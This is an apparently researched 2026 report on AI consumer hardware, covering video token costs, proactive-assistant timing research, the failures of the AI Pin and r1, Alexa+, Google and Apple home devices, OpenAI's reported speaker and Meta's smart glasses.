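At one frame a second, an hour of video uses 3,600 times as many tokens as a single frame. The table uses GPT-Realtime-2's rate of $5 per million image tokens, as reported in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The token counts are from Google's models, and OpenAI's models may use more or fewer tokens per frame, so the prices are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

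| Setting | Tokens per frame | Tokens per hour | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, low or medium resolution | 70 | 252,000 | $1.26 |
| Gemini Live 2.5, an older model | 258 | 928,800 | $4.64 |
| Gemini, high resolution | 280 | 1,008,000 | $5.04 |

Even the cheapest of these costs about $20 for a 16-hour day, or $600 a month. A single detailed photo of the jar, at 1,120 tokens, costs about half a cent. An hour of conversation with GPT-Live-1 costs $3, or $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of whatever the model in the background uses. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these prices for outside developers.

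Video can cost much more than the simple calculation predicts. In *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer who streamed one frame a second expected to pay for 0.93 million tokens an hour, but Google billed about 9 million. Google probably charges for earlier frames again each time the model responds, because the model rereads them. At OpenAI's rate, 9 million tokens would cost $45. OpenAI charges a tenth as much for images it has recently processed and stored, so the hour would cost about $8.70 if every repeated frame qualified for the lower rate.

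The frames also use up the model's context. GPT-Realtime-2 can hold 128,000 tokens, so at 70 tokens a frame, about half an hour of video would fill it, even without any speech.

Developers can avoid some of this by processing only part of a video. In September, Google introduced a mode that lets Gemini choose which parts to load, cutting token use by up to 88%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*. That would help a device search the afternoon's footage for lost keys. It would help less with warning a cook before a pan catches fire, because the device has to process each moment as it happens.

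### Assistants that speak first

A proactive assistant has no wake word or question to respond to, so its software has to decide from moment to moment whether to speak. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) tested this using 170 sessions, totaling 12.9 hours, from HoloAssist. In those recordings, people carried out practical tasks, such as assembling things, while a human instructor watched through a worn camera and gave spoken advice. Each model received the video, the sound and a list of the steps in the task. Every second, the model that Kim trained processed one frame and one second of audio, then either spoke or stayed silent.

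A model's remark counted as well timed if it began no more than 2.5 seconds before or 1.5 seconds after one of the instructor's. Precision is the share of the model's remarks that were well timed, and recall is the share of the instructor's remarks that the model matched. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
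| GPT-Realtime-2 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, before Kim's training | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ProAssist, an earlier research system that writes text | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EgoVoice, Kim's best-timed main version | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The commercial models almost never spoke, because they wait for the user to say something, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they understood the video. Kim also tested older models than GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live, and Google lists "proactive video" as a new feature of Gemini 4 Live. The results may already understate what the best products can do.

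EgoVoice matched the instructor's timing far more often, but about half of its remarks still came at other times. It made 5.6 remarks in an average session of four and a half minutes, so about three per session were mistimed, or nearly 40 an hour. Some of these would not have annoyed the user, since a second human instructor would also have chosen different moments. But users would soon switch off a device that made 40 unwanted comments an hour. EgoVoice also missed about 70% of the moments when the instructor had spoken, and in 28% of the matched cases that called for an action, the user began before it had finished talking.

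These two kinds of error trade off against each other. When Kim changed a training setting so that the model spoke more, recall rose to 0.37, but precision fell to 0.40 and an AI judge rated its help lower. Without the list of steps, an earlier version's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.24 and its correctness rating fell from 2.4 to 1.9 out of 5. A device in a real kitchen often won't be told what its owner is trying to make, and other projects are working on this gap. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses sensors in smart glasses to follow a long task step by step, and *Vinci2* (2026) adds a longer memory of what the wearer has been doing.

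Kim also had crowd workers compare clips of the trained model, EgoVoice, with clips of the untrained one. They preferred EgoVoice in 45% of cases and the untrained model in 33%, and called the rest ties. The difference is real but modest. All the tests used recordings, so nobody could follow or ignore the advice, or tell the assistant to be quiet.

Asking the user before acting can prevent mistakes, but it also interrupts the user. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a research assistant called Satori that gave mismatched guidance when the user did something outside the camera's view, and that broke up the task with frequent requests for confirmation. The survey suggests adjusting the amount of checking to the stakes. An unclear object might justify a second look, and operating a connected appliance might require explicit permission.

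Some proactive help is much easier because it does not need video or split-second timing. For example, OpenAI's speaker might reportedly remind a user about an early flight, which depends on a departure time in an email that the software can check at any point the evening before. If the first products offer any unprompted help, it will probably be mostly of this kind.

### Why the AI Pin and the r1 failed

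In spring 2024, two startups began shipping AI devices that got terrible reviews. Humane's AI Pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. Rabbit's r1, a handheld gadget with a screen and camera, cost $199.

Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's r1 had little trouble detecting when a question began and ended, because owners pressed a touchpad on the Pin or a button on the r1 while they spoke. But the Pin sent almost every request over a mobile network to a server, and reviewers often waited several seconds for a wrong answer. Instead of a screen, it used a laser to project text onto the wearer's palm, and the text was hard to read in daylight. The Pin also overheated. In June 2024, Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire.

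The r1 failed mostly at carrying out tasks. Rabbit had promised a "large action model" that would operate apps for the owner, but at launch the device worked with only four outside services, and orders through them often went wrong. Early units' batteries also drained within hours, even when idle, until Rabbit released an update. The r1's battery holds about four times as much energy as the one in Meta's glasses, so the software caused much of the problem.

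Delay has eased the most since then. A model that starts speaking in 0.39 seconds removes the most obvious complaint about the Pin, at least for questions the model can answer without help. Models also give better answers. The r1's main weakness was operating software, and models can now operate far more of it, though an agent still needs permission to use someone's accounts. Power and heat problems have eased much less, because a small wearable device still has little room for a battery and few ways to shed heat.

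AI devices depend on servers as much as ever. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane for $116 million, and on February 28 Humane shut down the service behind its Pin. After that, the $699 device could still report its battery level but could not answer questions. GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live also run in data centers, so a speaker built on either would stop answering if the company behind it shut down the service.

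## Speakers and displays in the home: Amazon, Google and Apple

An advantage of depending on servers is that a company can improve a speaker years after selling it. Most of Alexa runs in Amazon's data centers, so Amazon can give an old Echo speaker a new model without changing the hardware. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says there are more than 600 million Alexa devices. If OpenAI sold ten million speakers, which would be an excellent result for a first product, it would have less than 2% as many.

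The assistant is hard to replace without breaking what people already do with it. Owners have set up morning routines, named their lamps and got used to checking in on grandparents through the speaker. Amazon staff said in a 2025 conference talk that owners had also connected more than a billion other devices to Alexa, according to Kazuya's automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### How Alexa+ handles a request

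The original Alexa, launched in 2014, matched each request to a list of known patterns. "Set a timer for ten minutes" fit one of them, so the software picked out the number and sent a single command. Engineers call such a system deterministic, because the same words always lead to the same action. It was reliable but required specific phrasing. To use another company's service, people had to say "Alexa, ask", followed by the service's name and an instruction. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, concedes that this was unnatural.

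Amazon demonstrated an Alexa built on a large language model in September 2023 but did not announce Alexa+ until February 2025. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the team lacked data and chips, and that Amazon had repeatedly put its cloud business first. Amazon disputed their account. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, later said the change required completely redesigning the underlying technology (Automated, *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era*, 2026).

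In the conference talk, the Amazon product manager Sai Rupanagudi gave the example of a dog, Daisy, whom a visitor feeds while her owners are at work. Rupanagudi asked Alexa+ to send an alert on any day when Daisy had not been fed by noon. The request goes through roughly these steps:

1. As soon as the speaker hears "Alexa", the system starts to load information it may need, such as the speaker's time zone and details of the owner's account.
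2. A language model chooses an "expert", Amazon's name for a group of systems and instructions that handles one kind of task. "Let me know" could call for the notification, reminder or calendar expert. Luu Tran, an engineer on the project, thinks this is probably the hardest step, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong choice.
3. The model chooses one of the expert's APIs, the fixed commands through which one program controls another.
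4. The model fills in the details, including the deadline, how often to check, whom to alert and what the message should say. For this it needs to know that Daisy is a cream-colored golden retriever and which camera can see her.
5. The expert carries out the command, and Alexa confirms it within a couple of seconds. The daily check of the camera happens in the background.

Alexa+ also matches each request with a suitable language model from a selection that includes Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. When a company offers no API for a task, Alexa+ can operate the company's website as a person would. Both features matter for OpenAI because Amazon can buy access to a better model when someone else develops one, and it doesn't need a separate connection to every business its customers might want to use.

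### Why lights and timers can get worse

The old system could mishear "turn on the kitchen light" or fail to match it to a pattern. A generative model can also fail in several other ways.

Errors compound, as Tran pointed out. Suppose that a request takes four choices (the expert, the API, the details it needs and their values), that the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The whole request then succeeds

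0.95⁴ = 81% of the time.

If each choice is right 99% of the time, the whole command succeeds 96% of the time. These rates are illustrative, but even at 96%, a household that gives 25 commands a day would see about one failure a day, often on something the old Alexa did correctly for years.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and they sometimes make things up. Amazon acknowledges in its explanation of Alexa+ that this can be tolerable in a chat but not when the software controls a home. In Rupanagudi's example, someone remarks that it looks dark, and the model correctly infers that the person wants a light on but then tries to switch on a lamp the household doesn't own.

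Some of the obvious fixes made Alexa+ less accurate. The engineers first gave the model examples of requests with the correct commands, which helped. As they found bugs, they added more examples, and accuracy fell, partly because some examples contradicted each other. Extra context can also lower accuracy. A list of the lamps in the house helps the model with "turn on the lights" but makes it worse at "play some music". The team eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that each API's purpose was clear without examples.

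The last problem is speed. A model is often more accurate if it first writes out its reasoning, but Tran's team found that generating text takes far longer than reading it. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 150 tokens of reasoning would delay the light by a second and a half. Amazon therefore turned this reasoning off in the version customers use. It also saved the model's processing of instructions that don't change between requests, so the model doesn't have to repeat that work for a common command like "Alexa, stop".

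A company could avoid much of this by keeping the old pattern matcher for simple commands and sending only the rest to a language model. But the system would still need a way to tell which requests are simple. "Turn off the lights when the film ends" begins with the same words as the simple command "turn off the lights" but needs much more work.

### What Alexa+ costs and how much people use it

Amazon includes Alexa+ in Prime, its paid delivery and video membership. Members can use it on Echo Show displays, Echo Dot speakers, tablets, the Alexa app and the web, according to Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. When Amazon announced Alexa+, it set the US price for non-members at $19.99 a month, while Prime cost $14.99. Anyone willing to pay for Alexa+ was better off joining Prime, so the separate price is best understood as a reason to join Prime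 or stay.

Amazon is repeating this approach abroad. It opened free early access to Alexa+ in Japan on 29 October 2026. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reports that the service will later cost 3,000 yen a month, with no extra charge for Prime members. OpenAI also has subscriptions, but it has no delivery service or video library to help pay for an assistant.

A day before the Japanese launch, Amazon introduced a $99.99 Echo Dot, an Echo Studio speaker with a camera, a 16-inch display called the Echo Show 16, a bedside clock and a photo frame (Amazon, 2026). Part of the Dot's chip runs AI on the device to filter out background noise and help detect when someone is talking to Alexa. The Dot can also control compatible lights, locks and thermostats without a separate hub. Earlier in October, Amazon had announced three tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229 (Keith,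 2026). The tablets also have Google's Play store, so they are less clearly AI devices than an Echo.

The Echo Studio with Home Camera is the closest product to the speaker OpenAI reportedly plans. It costs $249.99, $30 more than the same speaker without a camera. Owners can hold a board game up to the camera and ask for the rules, or show it an empty cereal box and reorder the cereal. OpenAI's speaker would reportedly also recognize nearby objects and let people buy things, so neither ability would be new.

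In the same announcement, Amazon said that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences", and that they talked to Alexa two to three times more. These figures, from 28 October 2026, are Amazon's latest, but they are hard to interpret because "new Alexa experiences" may well cover more than Alexa+ on speakers. By Amazon's count, Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its store, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). People can use that assistant without owning an Echo, so the number who use Alexa+ at home could be much smaller.

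The engagement figure probably reflects a real change, since people have more to say to an assistant that can hold a conversation. But failed commands can also raise engagement, as when someone has to ask three times before a lamp turns on. Amazon's figures don't separate repeated requests from other use, and independent tests of how often Alexa+ carries out household commands are scarce. The most informative evidence comes from Amazon's own engineers, who described the problems candidly but as mostly solved.

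### Google: a strong model and months of repairs

Google has followed much the same plan. Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays that people already own, and Google also sells a new speaker designed for it, the Google Home Speaker. Google announced the speaker in October 2025 at a price of $99.99, and the first reviews appeared in late June 2026.

Ingraham's *Google Home Speaker review* (2026) describes the hardware as a modest update and says the main question is whether Gemini makes a good home assistant. Part of Gemini for Home costs extra, and Stuff's *Google's new Home Speaker is fine* (2026) complains that this includes the smartest feature. That feature is presumably Gemini Live, the free-flowing conversation mode, which Google had put in a plan starting at $10 a month. Amazon includes its better assistant in a membership that many customers already pay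 for, so Google's is harder to sell.

Users reported faults almost immediately. *The Google Home Speaker is already experiencing problems* (Morgan, 2026) describes complaints by 6 July about both the new speaker and other Google devices. Simultaneous faults on old and new hardware suggest a problem in the shared software. Because the speakers are updated from a data center, a bad change can reach millions of homes at once.

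Google improved Spotify playback, lighting controls and broadcast messages in Gemini for Home in August, but many users remained unhappy (Morgan, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*). TechRadar's *'I just hope this all gets fixed soon'* quotes complaints about "missing and broken features". An October update was supposed to make Gemini more reliable (Morgan, 2026, *This Google Home update just made Gemini more reliable*). An update on 30 November made Gemini easier to talk to and fixed what Morgan calls a big problem with the speaker (2026, *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to*).

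People rarely post about lights that work, so these complaints can't show how common the faults were. At least one professional reviewer had a better experience. Doud's *Google Home Speaker Review* (2026), published in August, calls the speaker "Solid, Dependable, And Slow" in its title. Still, Google was fixing basic household functions five months after the speaker came out, despite having some of the best models in the world and years of smart home experience.

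The slowness may be easier to fix. The quicker Gemini 4 Live would help in conversation, but a lamp won't necessarily turn on sooner if the system still takes as long to choose the right command.

### Apple: a display that relies on the iPhone

Apple announced a home display, the HomeView, on 13 October 2026, with sales set to begin on 13 November. It costs $299 and has a seven-inch square screen on a small speaker base or a wall mount. MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026) also lists a $149 HomePod mini speaker with a faster chip and a $299 Apple TV box that adds microphones for Siri, both announced the same day.

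The HomeView recognizes up to six people by their faces and shows each person their own messages, calendar and reminders. It runs Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, which depends partly on Google's Gemini models. Anyone can ask it general questions or request music. According to Apple's press release, the HomeView must be paired with a recent iPhone or iPad to use personal information or act in apps. It would therefore be much less useful to a family with Android phones.

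Voorhees (2026), in *Apple HomeView Review Roundup*, collects scores ranging from 8.4 out of 10 at Engadget to 2.5 out of 5 at Tom's Guide, whose reviewer wanted the HomeView to work more like a small television. The Verge gave it 7 out of 10 and found it powerful enough to run a smart home yet simple enough for everyone in the house, but its reviewer also found that text messages sometimes stayed on the screen after their owner walked away, so the next person could read them. AppleInsider, in *Apple HomeView review* (2026), saw potential but did not yet recommend the device to everyone. Jewiss (2026), in *Apple HomeView Review*, thought the device's convenience justified the price.

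*HomeView review* (Snell, 2026) has the most useful comparison with Amazon and Google. Snell kept both companies' displays in the kitchen for years and describes them as slow, with mediocre screens and poor connections to the rest of the home. Amazon's also kept showing new kinds of marketing. Apple's HomeView was faster and fit in with Snell's other Apple products, but its controls were surprisingly limited. From one of the main screens, Snell could only turn a dimmable lamp on to full brightness, and had to open a separate app to dim it. Snell had returned the Echo Show long before, so the comparison doesn't cover Alexa+ or Amazon's latest hardware.

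Much of the praise for the HomeView is for its screen, sound and connection to the iPhone. People also use it largely by swiping and tapping through pages of widgets, which makes it a borderline AI device.

| Product | Status in early December 2026 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | On sale since 28 October | $99.99 |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | On sale since 28 October | $249.99 |
| Google Home Speaker | On sale; first reviews in June | $99.99 when announced in 2025 |
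| Apple HomePod mini (second generation) | Announced 13 October | $149 |
| Apple HomeView | On sale since 13 November | $299 |
| OpenAI's speaker | Reported, not announced | $300 to $400, reported |

### What OpenAI's speaker would have to do better

*OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (Wallace, 2026) presents the reported speaker as a rival to Alexa more than to the iPhone. At the reported price, the speaker would cost three or four times as much as an Echo Dot. Amazon and Google can also offer people a new assistant without requiring a purchase, while every OpenAI customer would have to buy and set up the new device.

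A stronger model could plausibly be enough. The difficulties Amazon's engineers described come largely from the limits of language models, and Tran said that examples had been most useful when models were less capable. A small gain in accuracy also prevents many failures, because errors compound across the choices in a request. In the earlier calculation, raising the accuracy of each choice from 95% to 99% cut failed requests from 19% to 4%. A good enough model could therefore match the old command system on lights and timers and also handle requests like the one about Daisy.

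The incumbents' customers may also be easy to win over. Snell put a Google display in the recycling pile and says the HomeView will stay in the kitchen. Replacing a kitchen speaker mostly means reconnecting some lamps, while replacing a phone means moving apps, photos and messages. Reconnecting them is getting easier because Amazon, Apple and Google all support Matter, a standard that lets one lamp or lock work with several companies' assistants. OpenAI could adopt Matter and control many products without negotiating with each manufacturer, though it hasn't said it will.

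Google's experience is the main evidence against this argument. Its models are excellent, but people still complained for months about problems with lighting and music. The difficulty seems to be connecting a model to thousands of different products and services, and testing it in enough real homes to find the failures. Amazon had a decade of experience with that and still had to redo most of its system. OpenAI has no public record in smart-home control.

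A lead in models is also hard to turn into a lead in speakers. Amazon can route a difficult request to Claude, and Apple uses Google's technology in Siri, so a company that already has customers can get a strong model from another company. OpenAI's advantage shrinks further because speakers have to answer quickly, while its best models do especially well when they have time to reason at length.

OpenAI also depends on other companies for some of what the speaker would reportedly do. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its store and could block OpenAI's too. The HomeView gets its owner's messages and calendar from the owner's iPhone, which Apple also controls. OpenAI can reach some of the same information through the plugins it added in October, but only as long as Apple allows it. A speaker shared by a family would also have to avoid reading one person's email aloud to another,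 the equivalent of the HomeView's mistake with text messages.

Integration and reliability will probably decide whether a household makes OpenAI's device its main speaker. Google's experience is the best evidence, because Google ran the same model on old and new speakers and people still judged the product by whether the music played. A stronger model matters more for requests that current speakers handle badly or that nobody thinks to make, such as working through a full inbox while cooking.

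OpenAI could therefore avoid the hardest part of competing in the home by leaving the lights and thermostat to Alexa. Owners could still carry OpenAI's speaker from room to room. OpenAI would then need to connect its speaker to far fewer household products, and a failed command would do less damage. But the speaker would have to be worth more than $300 to people who already have a cheaper speaker in the kitchen and ChatGPT on their phone.

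## Glasses and other worn devices: Meta, Google and Apple

OpenAI is reportedly building a speaker that its owner could carry from room to room, but it would be little use in a supermarket. A phone can read a label there, but someone has to take it out and aim it. Camera glasses already point where the wearer is facing, and their microphones are a few centimeters from the wearer's mouth. Someone with wet hands can ask how long to boil the pasta, and the glasses can send a picture of the packet with the question. The wearer also has them on at unplanned moments, such as when a stranger at a party mentions a name, which gives an assistant more material for memory and unprompted help.

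Devices that people wear all day have to be small, which causes most of their weaknesses. Glasses have too little battery to stream video all day. In "live AI", the model continuously processes input from the camera and microphones, and Meta admitted in 2025 that people could use it for only an hour or two, according to CGMagazine's *Meta Connect 2025 Showcases Three New AI Glasses Built for Everyday Use* (2025). Heat is also a problem because the electronics sit against the wearer's head.

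Weight matters more in glasses than in a device carried in a pocket. Meta's new glasses without a camera weigh 43 grams and its camera models weigh 51.5 to 53.8 grams, according to *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026). Meta could also move the heavy parts off the face, as it plans to do with its VR Glasses, a $1,300 headset due in 2027. The headset weighs only about 100 grams because its processor, battery and storage are in a puck that clips to a pocket, according to *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses will weigh less than a stick of* (Horaczek, 2026). The drawback is that the wearer again has to carry something the size of a phone.

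### Meta's glasses without a display

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. They introduced the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023. It has a camera at the corner of the frame, several microphones, and small speakers in the arms that leave the ears open. The wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks a question. The glasses send the sound, and sometimes a photo, to a phone, which sends them on to Meta's servers. The speakers then play the answer.

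In September 2025 Meta released a second generation with eight hours of battery life, starting at $379. It also announced the $499 Oakley Meta Vanguard, a wraparound model for athletes that lasts up to nine hours and was due out that October, according to brainai-pro's *Meta Connect 2025* (2025). The range grew quickly in 2026:

- In March, Meta released the Ray-Ban Meta Optics Styles, whose specifications it later reused in its own brand, according to it-daily's *Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding*.
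- In June, it launched Meta Glasses, its first pairs without the Ray-Ban or Oakley name. They started at $299, with Meta promising more than eight hours of battery life.
- In September, it announced a slimmer third generation of the Ray-Ban Meta with a longer battery life, which Schoon (2026), in *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*, covers. It also announced the Adventurer, a Meta-branded model starting at $249, and the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera.

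The Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera, went on sale on 13 October from $349, $100 more than the cheapest new glasses with one. Buyers are presumably paying extra for the Ray-Ban name, the styling and the lower weight. This is awkward for AI model developers, because people won't buy a frame that doesn't suit them just because it runs a better model. Meta now offers more than 100 styles, according to Android Central's *Meta has over 100 different AI glasses styles*.

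Meta can also improve glasses after selling them, much as Amazon can with an old Echo. The June glasses came with Muse Spark, the first AI model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta also brought it to existing Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in the United States and Canada. Meta (2026) also announced 14 more languages for live translation, and walking directions for glasses without a display.

Some of the other additions have little to do with a large model. One takes several photos at once and recommends the best. Another, Hearing Enhancement, amplifies the voice of the person in front of the wearer. It costs an extra $149 on its own and is included in the Meta One subscription. Android Central's reviewer tried it with earplugs in and found speech much easier to follow, though earplugs only roughly imitate hearing loss.

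### The Ray-Ban Display and its wristband

The Meta Ray-Ban Display went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2025 for $799, including a wristband. It adds a small color screen to the right lens, which can show messages, directions, captions for a conversation, or the assistant's answers.

A projector small enough to fit in the frame, called a light engine, shines the image into a waveguide, a thin layer of glass inside the lens. The light enters at an angle that keeps it bouncing between the glass's two surfaces. Partly reflective layers in the glass then direct some of it toward the eye. The wearer sees an image that seems to float ahead and can still see the street through the same lens.

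A display like this can only add light to the scene, so it can't show black, and a dim image would vanish against a bright sky. Meta (2025) says the display reaches 5,000 nits, a unit of brightness. A recent iPhone reaches about 3,000 nits outdoors.

The image is also small. It has 600 by 600 pixels and covers about 20 degrees of the wearer's view, measured diagonally. A 6.3-inch phone held 30 centimeters away covers about 30 degrees and has almost nine times as many pixels. The glasses work well for showing a text message or an arrow at a street corner, but picking concert seats from a plan of the hall would be much easier on a phone.

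The display makes the glasses heavier and shortens their battery life to six hours. They weigh 69 grams, about 15 grams more than the heaviest camera model that Gangwar covers. TechRadar's *Meta Connect 2025* (2025) calls them "noticeably chunky", though its staff found them no less comfortable in a short demonstration.

A screen that nobody can touch needs some other means of control. Speaking is no good in a meeting, and tapping the side of the frame is slow. Meta's answer is the Neural Band, which reads electrical signals from the muscles by a method called surface electromyography. It works in four steps:

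1. To pinch a finger and thumb together, the brain sends signals down the nerves to muscles in the forearm.
2. The muscle fibers produce tiny voltages as they contract, and these spread to the skin.
3. Electrodes on the inside of the band measure the voltages many times a second.
4. A neural network matches the pattern to a gesture, and the band sends the result to the glasses. A pinch with the index finger selects something, for instance, and sliding the thumb along the finger scrolls.

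The band measures signals the nerves have already sent to the muscles, and does not read thoughts. The movement can be very small, and the hand can be in a pocket or under a table, out of a camera's view.

The matching is the difficult step because arms differ and people never put a band on in quite the same place. Meta's researchers trained their models on recordings from thousands of people so that a new wearer could start without a long calibration. Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues described the results in *Nature* in 2025. With a research version of the band, people who were not in the training data made 0.88 correct gestures a second and wrote 20.9 words a minute by moving a finger as if holding a pen. Adapting the handwriting model to one person improved its accuracy by 16%.

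At 20.9 words a minute, writing a 20-word message with the band takes 57 seconds. Typing it on a phone takes 33 seconds at the average speed of about 36 words a minute that Palin and colleagues measured in 2019, and dictating it takes less than ten. The band is therefore good for selecting and scrolling silently, and slow but usable for writing when speaking aloud would be rude.

The band's battery lasts 18 hours, three times as long as that of the glasses. Still, Ray-Ban Display owners have two devices to charge besides a phone. Meta planned to sell the product in Canada, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in early 2026, but postponed those launches in January, citing limited supply.

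### What the glasses still need a phone for

Without a phone, Ray-Ban Meta glasses can take photos and record video, which they store until the phone is nearby. They need the phone for almost everything else. The owner sets them up in a companion app. They have no mobile connection, so the phone relays questions and answers between the glasses and Meta's servers. Calls, text messages and music also come from the phone.

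The Ray-Ban Display works in the same way. Its screen reduces how often the wearer has to look at the phone, but without the phone it would lose most of what is worth showing. A maker could add a mobile modem to the frames, as Apple has with some watches since 2017, but the modem would drain an already small battery and add heat next to the wearer's skin. Using the phone's connection is the sensible engineering choice for now.

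The arrangement makes Meta's position weaker than its hardware suggests, because every question passes through a phone whose software Apple or Google controls.

### How many glasses companies sell

EssilorLuxottica said in February 2026 that it had sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 together. Growth has since slowed. The company's wearables revenue rose by 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter of 2026 (EssilorLuxottica, 2026). A year earlier, revenue from the Ray-Ban Meta had more than tripled (Fortune, 2025).

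EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue was €486 million, up from €402 million, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That is 6.5% of the company's revenue for the quarter. The total includes Nuance Audio hearing products, and the company gave no separate figure for AI glasses. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, reports that Ray-Ban Meta sales grew more slowly than earlier in the year.

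Meta's own results are even harder to interpret because its Reality Labs division also sells virtual-reality headsets, so a fall in headset sales can hide growth in glasses. The division's revenue fell by 2% in the first quarter, even though Meta reported many more people wearing its glasses. VectorShift's summary of the second-quarter earnings call says glasses sales exceeded expectations, but gives no figure. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Reality Labs had third-quarter revenue of $443 million and far larger costs.

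The market research firm Omdia estimated that 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Meta. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, put growth in the same period at 263%, according to *263 Prozent mehr KI-Brillen* (2026), an advertisement on a German financial site. The growth figures probably differ so much because the firms define AI glasses differently or disagree about how many shipped in 2025. Both firms count glasses shipped, some of which may still be unsold.

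Omdia's figure for unit growth and EssilorLuxottica's for revenue growth are compatible, because they cover different months and Meta has been adding cheaper models, so revenue could easily grow more slowly than unit sales. Some buyers may also have waited for the models announced in late September. But the third-quarter figures are the most recent evidence, and they don't show a market still doubling every year.

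### How many people use the AI

Sales of these glasses are a poor guide to how many people use the AI, because someone can buy them for music, phone calls or holiday videos and never ask the assistant anything.

The best public figure on use comes from Meta's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. According to Belcourt's summary, Meta said the number of people using its AI glasses each day was tripling year over year. The figure has no base number, and someone who only listened to podcasts would presumably count as a daily user. The increase is also about what one would expect from new buyers alone. EssilorLuxottica's figures imply that it had sold about 2 million pairs by the end of 2024 and 9 million by the end of 2025, or 4.5 times as many. If daily users only tripled over roughly the same period, a smaller share of the glasses was in daily use. This is only weak evidence of a decline,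 because the dates don't match exactly and some owners have replaced an older pair.

Meta says it left the camera out of the Ray-Ban Meta Audio because people mainly use the audio function on its camera glasses, Android Central reports. Meta also had another motive, since the public dislikes glasses that can film strangers. But if this explanation is even roughly right, most use of the camera glasses does not depend on the wearer's view, which is the main thing glasses offer an AI model that earbuds do not. Meta has not said how much of the audio use, if any, is spoken questions to the assistant.

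Meta also reported that daily interactions with Meta AI rose by 60% after it introduced Muse Spark. The figure covers WhatsApp, Instagram and Meta's other apps, so it is not evidence about glasses.

The case for the glasses is much clearer for blind and low-vision people. According to Meta (2025), they use the glasses to find things in a room and read food labels, and rehabilitation centers for blind US veterans issue them. A person holding a cane has only one free hand and may find it hard to aim a phone's camera at something they can't see. A camera worn on the face is very useful to them, and a slow answer is better than none. This is good evidence that the technology can be useful, but we can't infer from it how often a typical buyer uses the glasses.

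### Google's glasses and Apple's plans

Google is developing glasses that use Android XR, its version of Android for headsets and glasses. In May 2025 it named Samsung as its hardware partner and the eyewear brands Gentle Monster and Warby Parker as designers of the first frames. That December it described two types for 2026, one with cameras, microphones and speakers but no display, and another with a display in the lens. Meta's range includes two similar types.

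Google's main advantage is the phone. Its developer tools let an Android app show a small part of its interface on the glasses while the app keeps running on the phone. The maker of a taxi app could show the car's arrival time in the lens without writing a new app. Meta can offer developer tools for its glasses too, but it can't build them into Android or iOS. Google can also use the quicker Gemini 4 Live in its glasses.

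Google has much less experience selling glasses. In October 2026, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, wrote that Google was set to launch them by the end of the year, according to the Reuters story. The launch was still upcoming in early December, according to coverage of Gemini 4 Live.

Apple has not announced any glasses. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the company had paused work on a lighter version of its Vision Pro headset to move staff to its smart glasses project. The first pair would have no display and would rely on an iPhone. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple aimed to release the glasses in 2027 and was also working on a camera pendant and AirPods with cameras. These reports come from unnamed sources, and Apple often develops products for years without releasing them.

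Apple already sells two very popular worn devices, the Apple Watch and AirPods, and both tend to leave some of the work to an iPhone. When people use AirPods to translate a conversation, for example, a recent iPhone does the translating. If the reports are right, Apple's glasses will add to what an iPhone can do and give people another reason to keep one.

### Pendants and wristbands that record

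Some startups have tried a simpler wearable, with microphones but no camera or screen. It records conversations through the day, and software turns them into transcripts, summaries and to-do lists. The owner can later ask questions about the conversations, such as what the plumber said about the boiler.

Sound is much easier to handle than video. An hour of continuous speech is roughly 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens when transcribed. An hour of video uses about 21 times as many tokens, even at one low-resolution frame a second. Recording sound also takes little power. Limitless, one of these startups, advertised 100 hours of battery life for its pendant.

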